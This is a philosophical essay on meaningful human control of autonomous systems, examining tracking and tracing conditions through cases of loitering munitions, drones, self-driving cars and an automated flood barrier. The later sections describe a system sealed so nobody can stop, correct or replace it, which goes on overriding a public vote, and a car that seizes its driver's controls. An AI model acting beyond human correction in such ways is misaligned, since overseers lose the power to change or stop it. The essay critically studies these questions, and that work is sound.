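They then add a second relation, between the system and people's reasons. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. The system has to get the facts right and also respond to people's reasons. A weapon that detected the children and attacked anyway would not respond to the commander's reasons. A weapon that aborted whenever it detected children, but could not distinguish a child from a fence post, would fail on the facts.

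We need to consider what a system would do in other circumstances because a good record can hide a fault. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the correct reading in a room at 20 degrees, and nobody can find the fault without warming or cooling the room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the point with an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures without error, but it relied on snow in the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

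These imagined situations are evidence about the system as it is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people, that what they would have done if they had had other reasons helps show that they are acting for reasons. Nobody needs to be able to create these situations. For example, a tester can establish that a weapon would ignore a ceasefire even if no ceasefire is expected.

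Tracking is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's standard in one respect. Matilda can ignore her mother's injury and remain responsible, because she can be blamed for it. A weapon cannot be blamed for failing to act on a reason that its sensors have registered, so it makes sense that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to act on the relevant reasons. They do not require it to do so perfectly. A system that works with probabilities can pass, and people have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

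Whether a system tracks something can also depend on who is using it. Suppose a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than there is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that it tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't. An army could therefore lose control of a weapon just by transferring it to another unit.

The system must also be able to take in the relevant reasons. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on generative AI, reports Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's (2026) point that users can formally take part in a process and still lack meaningful control if the system accepts only the preferences its model can recognise. A targeting console would have the same defect if a commander could enter a vehicle type and a search radius but could not mark a hospital.

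### Tracing

Tracing starts from the way we judge a drunk driver. The driver may be too drunk to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. We trace the responsibility back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace it to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a machine does must often be traced through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an airliner whose collision avoidance system steers it away from other aircraft. Before flying, the pilot should check, or have somebody else check, that the system will allow the pilot to do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of the earlier failure. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics,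 so if the pilot did everything properly, one of them may be responsible. This also means that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The condition itself requires the system's actions to be traceable to a "proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world.
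- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and because of their own role.

The first kind of understanding is technical. Kozlovski asks whether somebody must know a system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves, and answers that the framework is deliberately vague on this so that it can fit different settings. He discusses the case of Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects a candidate on the advice of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women and gives no reasons for its advice. Herbert knows that he is turning somebody down but cannot know that he is discriminating, so it would be unfair to hold him accountable for the discrimination. Knowing how to operate the program is not enough in this case.

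A military commander has a lot to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who thinks a general would have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A regulation can require generals to assess all this without making them able to do it.

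Second, the person must understand that they are morally responsible for the system's effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that people who rely on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results. If commanders lack the training or experience with a weapon to see its actions as their own, it may be outside meaningful human control even if their legal duties are strict.

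This seems to excuse careless people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar objection from critics of Fischer and Ravizza, that on their theory people could escape responsibility by failing to see themselves as responsible, even though we often blame them for exactly that failure. The condition can avoid this problem because it includes the words "or are in a position to understand". A well-trained commander who shrugs off responsibility was in a position to know better and so satisfies the condition, while an untrained commander may not have been. On this reading, the condition depends on whether the army gave its commanders a fair chance to understand their role.

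At least one person must have both kinds of understanding at the same time. This requirement goes beyond Fischer and Ravizza, since Fischer treats knowledge as a part of moral responsibility separate from control. Kozlovski notes that a company would not achieve tracing by arbitrarily declaring the safety driver of an autonomous car responsible for whatever the car does. The driver would need suitable training, and the car would have to give the driver a real way to act on that responsibility. Tracing is supposed to help before an accident as well as after it, by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to prevent one.

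### A munition near a village

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radar vehicles parked near a village. She has a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. The radars help the enemy shoot down her side's aircraft, so she has a strong reason to attack them, but she also has a strong reason not to kill the villagers.

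**Both conditions are met.** The munition attacks only when it detects both the right radar signal and the right shape of vehicle, and it breaks off if its camera detects people nearby. The army has tested it around villages, in different light, and with civilian lorries and weather radars as decoys. The commander has studied the results and knows that the camera misses people under trees, so she has excluded the orchard from the search area. She also knows that she will have to answer for the strike. Once the munition is in the air, nobody watches a screen or approves the attack, but headquarters can recall it and would do so if a ceasefire began.

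**Tracking fails.** This time the commander has an older munition, which dives at anything transmitting on the right frequency and can't be recalled. The village has a weather radar that sometimes uses that frequency. She has read the test reports and understands all this, and she accepts that she will be to blame if it goes wrong. She launches the munition anyway, hoping that only the enemy will be transmitting. By luck, it destroys a military radar and hurts no civilians. She meets the tracing condition, because she understood both what the munition could do and her own responsibility for it. But it would also have dived at the weather radar, or at a vehicle with children around it, if either had been transmitting on that frequency. Her reason for sparing the villagers made no difference to what the munition did, so it failed the tracking condition despite the good result.

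**Tracing fails.** The commander has the newer munition again, and its engineers have programmed it to stay away from trees. It would spare the family and respond to a recall, so it still tracks her reasons. She knows that people will hold her to account for using it. But the manufacturer keeps the test results secret and she has seen only a short demonstration, so she can't find out when the camera might miss somebody. The engineers know when it might, but they assume that the army alone is responsible for using the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar division between programmers and commanders and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, because no individual understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. If the munition killed a farmer through a fault the engineers had foreseen, the commander could say that she had no way of knowing about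 the fault, and the engineers could say that they had not sent the munition there.

**Both conditions fail.** The commander uses the older munition, but now an operator has to approve every attack. Whenever the munition picks up a signal, the operator's screen shows a red square labelled "radar vehicle", and the operator has ten seconds to respond. The manufacturer has falsely assured the army that the munition checks for people. The commander and the operator believe this claim and cannot test it. The engineers know the claim is false but think that the operator is responsible for the decision. The operator approves every attack. Tracking fails because nothing about the villagers can affect the attack, and tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

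### Control without an operator

Only the last of these four arrangements has a person in the loop, and it is the worst. The operator resembles Horowitz and Scharre's person with the light bulb. The arrangement fails the tracking condition because the approval carries no information about the village, and it fails the tracing condition because the person who gives the approval doesn't know what the weapon can do.

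An operator can still be useful. If the screen showed the area clearly and the operator had a minute to study it, the operator might notice the family and refuse approval. The system as a whole would then track the commander's reasons better, even though the munition had not changed. Human approval contributes to meaningful human control to the extent that it makes the system respond to reasons or gives somebody the understanding that tracing requires.

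In the arrangement that meets both conditions, nobody operates the munition after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with writers such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The military lawyer Mark Roorda replies that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that a controller need not be close to the weapon's effects in time or space, but they do not think existing procedures will be enough, because a commander can follow every step without understanding the weapon. In 2018 they also thought that the robots of the day could not make the distinctions required on an unstructured battlefield, so an unsupervised attack there would fail the test. They allowed that some fully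 autonomous defence systems might pass.

Tracking also gives a more precise answer to whether anybody must be able to intervene after launch, which governments disagree about. Somebody must be able to if the relevant reasons could change in the meantime and the machine couldn't respond to the change by itself. The newer munition can detect a family but not a ceasefire, so it needs the recall.

More strangely, a person with bad aims can have meaningful human control under this account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who, for military advantage, carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They argue that this case meets both conditions, since the weapon responds to her reasons, wrong as they are, and she is plainly culpable. The older munition therefore fails the tracking condition if its commander wants to spare the villagers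 but gambles with their lives, yet it may pass if the commander does not care about them.

This result is less absurd than it looks, because the ruthless commander gets what she wants from the weapon, while the other depends on luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful human control does not protect against evil controllers. But the result depends on treating the commander's reasons as the relevant ones, and the definition does not specify whose reasons count. If the relevant reasons were those of the lawmakers who protected civilians, the munition would fail in both cases.

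### Necessary conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a system that fails either one is not under meaningful human control. A system that meets both might still not be, because there could be a further condition they have not identified. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which develops the account for engineers, also calls the conditions necessary.

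An inspector can use the tracking and tracing conditions, as stated, to show that meaningful human control is missing, but not to certify that it is present. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, however, takes the 2018 paper to mean that there is meaningful human control as long as the two conditions apply to some of the people involved. A reader might also expect the conditions to be sufficient because the account is built on guidance control, which Fischer calls the necessary *and sufficient* control condition for moral responsibility.

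One possible further condition is the power to bring about a different outcome. Another may be needed because a system, unlike a mind, can involve several people. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, both requirements concern the same person: Matilda's mechanism responds to reasons, and it is her own. The 2018 conditions allow different people to fill these roles. Suppose the munition follows rules written by the defence ministry, and the only person who both understands it and accepts responsibility for it is an engineer at the factory. The munition tracks the ministry's reasons, and we can trace its actions to the engineer. Yet the officials who wrote the rules don't understand the weapon, the engineer did not decide to use it, and the commander who launched it may know only which button to press. Both conditions hold as worded, but it is hard to name anybody who is in control.

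Ratti also finds it unclear whether the account treats control as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. The munition's camera might detect people 90 times out of 100, or 99. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of "sufficient" responsiveness and expect the standard to vary. A care robot should respond more to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. This suggests that control comes in degrees and that somebody has to set a minimum for each use, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not do for weapons.

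Even a system that responds perfectly to reasons may face a choice that the reasons do not settle. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The munition could face such a choice if it found a radar about to guide missiles at an aircraft with a crew of two, while a farmer stood just close enough to the radar to be at risk from an attack. If the commander's reasons favour neither attacking nor waiting, no particular response counts as tracking them, but somebody would still have to program the munition to do one or the other.

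## Whose reasons must the system respond to?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not settle this question. They required only that the reasons belong to humans, so a weapon can meet the tracking condition while ignoring its operator if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else involved, such as a designer or legislator. They also accepted that choosing the relevant reasons means choosing which norms and values the system should follow. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

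Later writers have tried to narrow down which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour. Herman Veluwenkamp asks whether a "reason" is whatever moves a person to act or something that really counts in favour of acting.

### Proximal and distal reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) discusses a car that either a person or its software can drive. Suppose the car steers right. The driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work, and all of these explain the same turn. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, because it is close to the action. The plan to get home is more distal, meaning further from the action, and the ambition to do well at work is more distal still.

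How close a reason is to the car's action depends on time and complexity. A distal reason is usually more general, and it affects the car only through simpler reasons nearer to the action. The scale extends beyond the driver, because laws and social norms shape what people plan and intend. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, and governments supply the distal ones. The scale ranks reasons relative to one another, so absolute distance doesn't matter. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the intention to avoid the crater is still the most proximal reason, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

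The scale builds on a model from traffic psychology, in which John Michon divided driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this model made control too easy to achieve. A person who had only chosen the destination might count as in control, even without understanding how the car would get there. Software that operated the steering could count as a controller too.

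Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was running on Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It was responsive to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention. Its sensors did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was unready to take over, although he had not reacted to several warnings, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can give people *more* meaningful control. This seems right, and a test that only checked whether the driver could override the car would not show it.

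### A driver in a hurry

The scale is more contentious when the distal reasons belong to somebody else. Kozlovski imagines a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match and does not mind going slightly over the speed limit or ignoring a stop sign that people often overlook. Suppose the route passes a school, where the city has set a low limit because it wants fewer children to die on its roads. The car cannot satisfy both the passenger's reasons and the city's. The passenger's intention to accelerate is proximal, the plan to see the match is more distal, and the speed limit and the city's goal are more distal still.

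Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that a car could follow:

- Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
- Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

The car would therefore keep to the limit past the school but otherwise do what the passenger asked. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present this as one possible policy, which favours safety over individual freedom. Another policy could give drivers more say.

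Two of their stories show how far the rules might go. Lucy distrusts the software and drives herself home through thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. This overrides her intention to drive straight on but serves her plan to get home safely. John comes across the same wreck. He knows he ought to help, but he is tired and tries to drive past. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

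In both cases, a distal reason overrides a proximal one. Lucy would probably be glad of the result, but John's plans are set aside for the benefit of strangers, and only his case raises the question of who may overrule whom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like John's. They describe which reasons a car should track as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

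The scale cannot settle that question, because a more distal reason is not always more important. If a driver crosses a solid white line to avoid a child, a very proximal reason conflicts with a traffic law. Taken literally, the two rules would keep the car in its lane. One could reply that the law serves the more distal aim of saving lives, but then the car would have to identify each law's purpose and determine when to set the law aside.

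*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) compared two controllers for automated vehicles, one that follows the rules strictly and one that reconsiders its plan whenever the plan serves people's reasons too poorly. The first obeyed the regulations but neglected other priorities, while the second struck a better balance between the people involved. Interviews with experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) supported the idea that people at different distances from the car have different kinds of reasons. They also showed that several reasons often bear on a single manoeuvre, so a designer has to weigh them as well as order them.

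Kozlovski doubts that anybody can do this weighing by assigning each reason a number. He describes an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages or bad conditions, who must balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could score each consideration and calculate the best response, but the unit of measurement would be made up. This objection applies only partly to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is relative, not absolute. But without weights, their scale ranks the city's goal above the passenger's hurry whether the passenger is late for a match or bleeding to death.

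### What moves people and what counts in favour

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the items on the scale (intentions, plans, goals, values and norms) are not strictly reasons, because a person can have an intention without having a good reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains the distinction this argument relies on. Roughly, normative reasons favour an action, and motivating reasons are those for which somebody acts.

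In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. This belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, whatever she believes. She could also know it will rain but fail to see that this is a reason to take one. The most common view is that normative reasons are facts and motivating reasons are states of mind.

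The distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about whether to turn now and about whether a career is worth pursuing. Baum and colleagues also treat the two as independent. Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but apply it to normative reasons.

Veluwenkamp's main argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which the tracking condition rests. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on motivating reasons: the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will provide it. Fischer and Ravizza still deny that such a person is in control, because the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, the addict would count as in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons, and that anyone who borrows their account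 must too.

Which kind of reason a machine tracks often makes little practical difference for well-meaning people. The wreck, which Lucy did not know about, gave her a normative reason to swerve, and swerving also served her plan to get home safely. The two kinds of reason differ more when a person's plans are bad.

### A commander who wants prisoners killed

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to kill a group of prisoners, knowing that they have surrendered and that killing them is a war crime. One type of drone carries out any order she gives, while another recognises people who have surrendered and does not fire at them.

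If motives count, the obedient drone tracks hers, because it would have held its fire if she had wanted to spare the prisoners. She also meets the tracing condition, like the ruthless commander with the older munition. She is therefore in control and guilty, as we would judge her to be if she had used a rifle. But this means that an obedient tool of a criminal passes the test, so in this case the test doesn't help anyone who wanted meaningful human control in order to keep attacks lawful.

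The proximity scale seems to solve this problem, but only if legislators are better people than the commander. Perhaps the army programmed the other drone to refuse because legislators had banned the killing of prisoners. That drone tracks the legislators' more distal motives rather than the commander's, so they are in control instead of her. But suppose a government orders the killings and the commander wants to spare the prisoners. The government's policy is more distal than her intention, so under the two rules the drone would fire, unless its designers had included the law of war as an even more distal reason.

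If normative reasons count, the refusing drone passes the tracking condition whatever the government wants, because the prisoners' surrender is a decisive reason not to kill them. The obedient drone appears to fail, because that reason makes no difference to what it does. But the commander got exactly what she wanted from the obedient drone, so it is hard to say who controlled it if she didn't. Veluwenkamp himself says that a system is under an agent's meaningful human control if the agent has the kind of control that makes them morally responsible. So if the obedient drone is not under meaningful human control, the commander seems to have an excuse for murder.

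We can avoid this result by considering the commander and the drone together. Unlike the addict, the commander is able to respond to good reasons, even though she doesn't. She is therefore still responsible by Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, like Matilda, who keeps dancing after hearing that her mother is hurt. But by that standard her crime passes the test again, even though we are now counting normative reasons. The test protects the prisoners only if it requires the system to act on the good reasons in this case, which is more than Fischer and Ravizza require for blame.

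In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) rejects the link between control and moral reasons altogether. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when he has a visitor whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for turning up the heat, but he still controls it, and if the visitor falls ill, he is at fault. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using that control criminally. Wood calls a machine like this "will-extending", because it carries out what its user wants within limits the user has set.

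This gives the simplest account of the obedient drone, which is that the commander controls it and misuses it. Wood does not consider her case, since he assumes that those who develop and deploy the weapons act in good faith. On his view, stopping her would fall to other rules, not to the definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals, so Wood concedes little here. But they wanted a machine's behaviour to depend on moral reasons, and Wood gives that up.

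### Who decides which reasons are good?

Almost everybody outside the commander's army would agree about the prisoners, but most cases are less clear. Kozlovski points out that a car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, which seems sensible. It might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to bet a child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is doubtful that a car should prevent it.

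One proposal, which Kozlovski takes from Siebert and colleagues, is to give each machine a "moral operational design domain", a set of explicit moral limits on what it may do and which reasons it considers. The limits could forbid the car to judge a passenger's destination, or to drive on lawns except in an emergency. It would then take the gambler to the casino without destroying the flowers. This is a practical solution, but somebody has to set the limits, and the people the car affects may not agree with them. We then need to know whether those who set the limits had the authority to do so, and we cannot work that out from the idea of a normative reason.

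Saying that good reasons depend on what people want may not help. Veluwenkamp notes that some philosophers who believe this appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions. A machine that followed those wishes could override what everyone around it actually wanted. If it were right about the reasons, it might still meet the tracking condition, even if nobody could stop it.

Veluwenkamp raises a further problem for his own view. Some reasons belong to a particular person, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Others are "agent-neutral", which means they apply to everyone. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone has the same reason to increase happiness. If they are right, the operator of a self-driving car has no moral reasons that its designer lacks. We could then know that the car tracks good reasons without knowing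 whether the operator or the designer is responsible for a crash. Likewise, knowing that a weapon always minimised casualties would not settle who should answer for an unjust death.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways to respond. One could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out several widely held moral theories. One could return to motives, which always belong to somebody, but then Fischer and Ravizza's theory would no longer support the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. The tracking condition would require the system to follow good reasons, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone would identify who is in control and responsible. This separates the two conditions clearly, but it means that a person could count as being in control of a machine that followed none of their wishes.

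Baum and colleagues (2026) try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to people's roles. In their example, the head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence. She has a duty to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution, and a duty to make time for certain students because she supervises them. These reasons are normative because they apply whether or not she feels like acting on them. They are also hers, even if the moral considerations behind them apply to everybody. An agent that tracks them is tracking her reasons, so she can answer for what it does.

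This reply also works for the commander. Her role gives her a duty to protect prisoners, so a drone that refuses to kill them follows her reasons as an officer, even though she wants them killed. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases where someone has a suitable role. A harder problem is that institutions define roles, so a criminal government can make killing prisoners part of an officer's job. The drone would then refuse only if its designers had taken her duties from the law of war rather than from her government.

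## Is responding to human reasons enough for human control?

Responding to human reasons may be enough to make somebody responsible for what a machine does, but it is probably not enough to leave people in charge of the machine. A machine could respond to every good human reason, and its makers could understand it and accept responsibility for it, while nobody had the power to stop it. Whether such a machine is under human control depends on which of two kinds of control, distinguished by Fischer and Ravizza, is meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven included only one of them in their account.

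### A driver with a hidden device

A woman is driving towards a fork in the road. She decides to go left and turns the wheel, and the car goes left. She doesn't know that somebody has fitted the car with a device that detects which way she is about to steer. If she had started to turn right, the device would have taken over and sent the car left. Since she chose left, it did nothing.

The driver has guidance control over the turn, because her own decision produced it in the usual way, but she lacks regulative control, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome. In an ordinary car she would have both. Philosophers call this a Frankfurt-style case, after Harry Frankfurt, who used such examples in 1969 to argue against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided.

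Suppose she deliberately drives into a street party on the left-hand road. It would be strange to excuse her because of a device that never switched on. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility. Some critics answer that the driver did have an alternative, since she could at least have started to turn right. Fischer replies that this "flicker of freedom" is too slight to explain why we blame her.

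Under the theory, her responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the turn, which was her own deliberation. If she had tried to turn right, the device would have steered the car left, and she would not be responsible for going left. Her lack of regulative control therefore makes no difference to her responsibility as long as she wants to go where the device would send her.

### A flood barrier that nobody can stop

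Suppose a country hands its flood defences over to an automated system that opens and closes barriers along a large river. In a bad flood, the system decides where to send the water so that it does the least harm. The engineers worry that hackers or a corrupt minister might seize the controls, so they design the system so that nobody can switch it off or change its instructions after the first day. They understand thoroughly how it will behave, and they accept that people may blame them for what it does. The system works extremely well, and it takes account of everything a fair-minded person would consider, from the number of people in the water's path to how long an orchard takes to regrow.

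Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss a machine like this, but their conditions can be applied to it. The barrier meets the tracking condition by design, because it would send the water elsewhere if people were camping in a field. It also seems to meet the tracing condition, since the engineers understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

One could object that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect tracing to ensure that somebody can prevent unwanted outcomes. But the definition does not require this power to last as long as the machine runs, and the engineers could take any step they liked until the first day ended.

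Both conditions therefore appear to hold, but they are only necessary. The barrier might still not be under meaningful human control, but the account would then need a further condition to explain why.

### The case for calling it controlled

Wood comes close to saying yes, at least for weapons. He argues that users can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch, through what they decide beforehand. One of his examples is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Users who know this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. Each restriction rules out some unwanted results. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say that the users controlled the weapon but not the outcome, as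 when a soldier throws a grenade into a building that might have civilians inside.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be only in the policy loop. Similarly, he says he would still control his office thermostat for the rest of the day even if he could change its setting only early in the morning.

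Wood also gives a reason to doubt that the power to intervene is what gives people meaningful control. Some military software recommends targets and leaves every final decision to a person. People who trust the software more than themselves tend to defer to it, and Wood argues that they then lack meaningful control, even though they could refuse any recommendation.

Wood's argument applies only partly to the flood barrier. He can reset his thermostat tomorrow, and an army can decide not to launch the next weapon, but the engineers gave up any such ability when they sealed the barrier. Wood also thinks that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, and that people should be able to "meaningfully and foreseeably alter subsequent applications of force". His argument excludes systems that keep learning in the field. An army that cannot recall one weapon for an hour still controls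 how it fights its war, but it is less clear that a country still controls its river if it can never change what the barrier does.

The case of the driver with the hidden device suggests another argument that responding to human reasons is enough for human control, though Fischer and Ravizza do not apply the case to machines. The barrier does what people have good reason to want, just as the car goes where the driver wants. If nobody has a reason to use an off switch, the lack of one seems to make no difference.

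### The case against

That argument works only while people agree with what the barrier does. Suppose that after ten years the country votes to protect its farmland and let an old harbour district flood instead, with compensation for the people who live there. The barrier takes the vote into account, but its calculation still favours the harbour, so it continues to protect the harbour. By Fischer and Ravizza's own theory, a driver who tries to turn right and finds the car going left does not have guidance control over the turn. The voters seem to lack it too, because what happens to the river no longer depends on their decision.

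A defender might reply that this could not happen, since the vote is itself a reason and a perfectly responsive machine would respond to it. That depends on which kind of reason the barrier tracks. If it tracks what people want, it will follow the vote, and people can change its behaviour by asking, although they will have no remedy if it stops responding. But if it tracks what really counts in favour of an action, as Veluwenkamp recommends, it may overrule the vote because of other considerations, and might even be right to do so.

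A better reply for the defender is that people have good reason to want the final say over their own river, so a machine that responded to all good reasons would give way to them. This is plausible, but it still leaves the machine to judge when that reason outweighs the others. Some political philosophers argue similarly that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because everything depends on the master remaining kind.

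Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the right aims. On that description, the barrier is perfectly aligned. We can establish this by studying the barrier alone, but to find out whether people are in charge, we also have to ask what they can do. Critics of the tracking condition have likewise pointed out that a machine could meet it by deciding as a good person would. This would be human-like control but not control by humans, because no person would take part in the decision.

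TU Delft, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account, explains the idea to the public in terms closer to regulative control. *What is meaningful human control?* describes it as "a way to affect the outcome", so that people can take responsibility and act on it. The engineers could affect the outcome until they sealed the barrier, but nobody has been able to since.

### Adding a power to intervene

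One solution would be to add a third condition, perhaps that people with the proper authority must be able to stop, correct or replace the system in time to make a difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not propose this, although Roff and Moyes included something similar, timely intervention, in their requirements for weapons.

The condition would have to avoid Horowitz and Scharre's objection that nobody can recall a thrown rock. It could do so by requiring more power over a system the longer it runs and the more that might change in the meantime. The power to decide whether to launch may be enough for a missile that flies for a minute, but the power to decide whether to start a barrier that runs for decades is not enough. The problem is worse if a system outlives everyone who agreed to it.

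Another problem is that people can use an override badly. If the barrier's judgement is perfect, anyone who overrules it makes things worse. Airlines deal with this by limiting how pilots use an override without taking it away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how pilots defer by default to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, because it reacts faster and coordinates with the other aircraft. Pilots can still override it, and policies set out when they should, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden theirs.

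People might want such a power over the barrier for two reasons. One is insurance. Outside a thought experiment, nobody can be certain that a machine is perfect, and an off switch protects people if it isn't. This reason weakens as the evidence for the machine improves, so somebody who cares only about insurance should be willing, in principle, to give up the off switch one day. The other reason is self-government. People may be entitled to run their own affairs even if a machine would run them better, so somebody who cares about self-government should not give up the off switch, however good the machine is. The debate on weapons has seldom had to separate these reasons, because every real weapon makes mistakes.

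A power to intervene would not be enough by itself. Wood's example of the people who defer to targeting software shows this, as does the example of the person who presses a button whenever a light goes on. The third condition would have to supplement tracking and tracing.

Adding this condition would also create a problem for anyone who, like Veluwenkamp, defines meaningful human control as the control that responsibility requires. If Fischer and Ravizza are right that responsibility doesn't require the power to bring about a different outcome, then the new condition requires more than responsibility does, and we would have to give up the idea that control and responsibility always go together.

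### Are there any responsibility gaps?

That idea explains much of the appeal of meaningful human control, which many writers proposed as a way to close the responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there is no gap. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

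They give a fuller version of the argument in a later paper. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human being. They then argue as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
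3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame somebody.

A responsibility gap would require blame to be fitting and impossible at the same time, so they conclude that the concept is incoherent.

The argument must also assume that nobody can blame the machine itself. Otherwise blame could be fitting and possible even though no *human* deserved it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do assume that today's machines are not moral agents, so this is a minor repair. A more serious limitation is that the argument depends on how they define a responsibility gap. Parents whose child was killed by a self-driving car might use "gap" in a weaker sense, to mean that the death calls for an answer and nobody owes them one. The argument does not show that this sense is incoherent, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge other useful ways to understand responsibility gaps. In *What responsibility gaps are and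 what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Their account of particular cases is more persuasive than the general argument. They describe a factory in which a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators did their jobs properly, but the safety officers and managers had failed to put important protections in place. If we look only at the operators, nobody seems to be to blame, but the safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car with no operator if its engineers were negligent. It also means that people cannot escape blame by using machines. If a minister had the flood barrier sealed so that nobody could hold the government responsible for flooding the harbour, the minister would be to blame for having it sealed.

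Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reply to Sparrow, who compared an AI that bombs surrendering soldiers to a human pilot. They call this an anthropomorphic mistake, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than a pilot, and we do not think blame is missing when we do not blame a child. But Sparrow also compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. We do not excuse the people who send children to fight, so this comparison suggests that whoever deployed the weapon is to blame.

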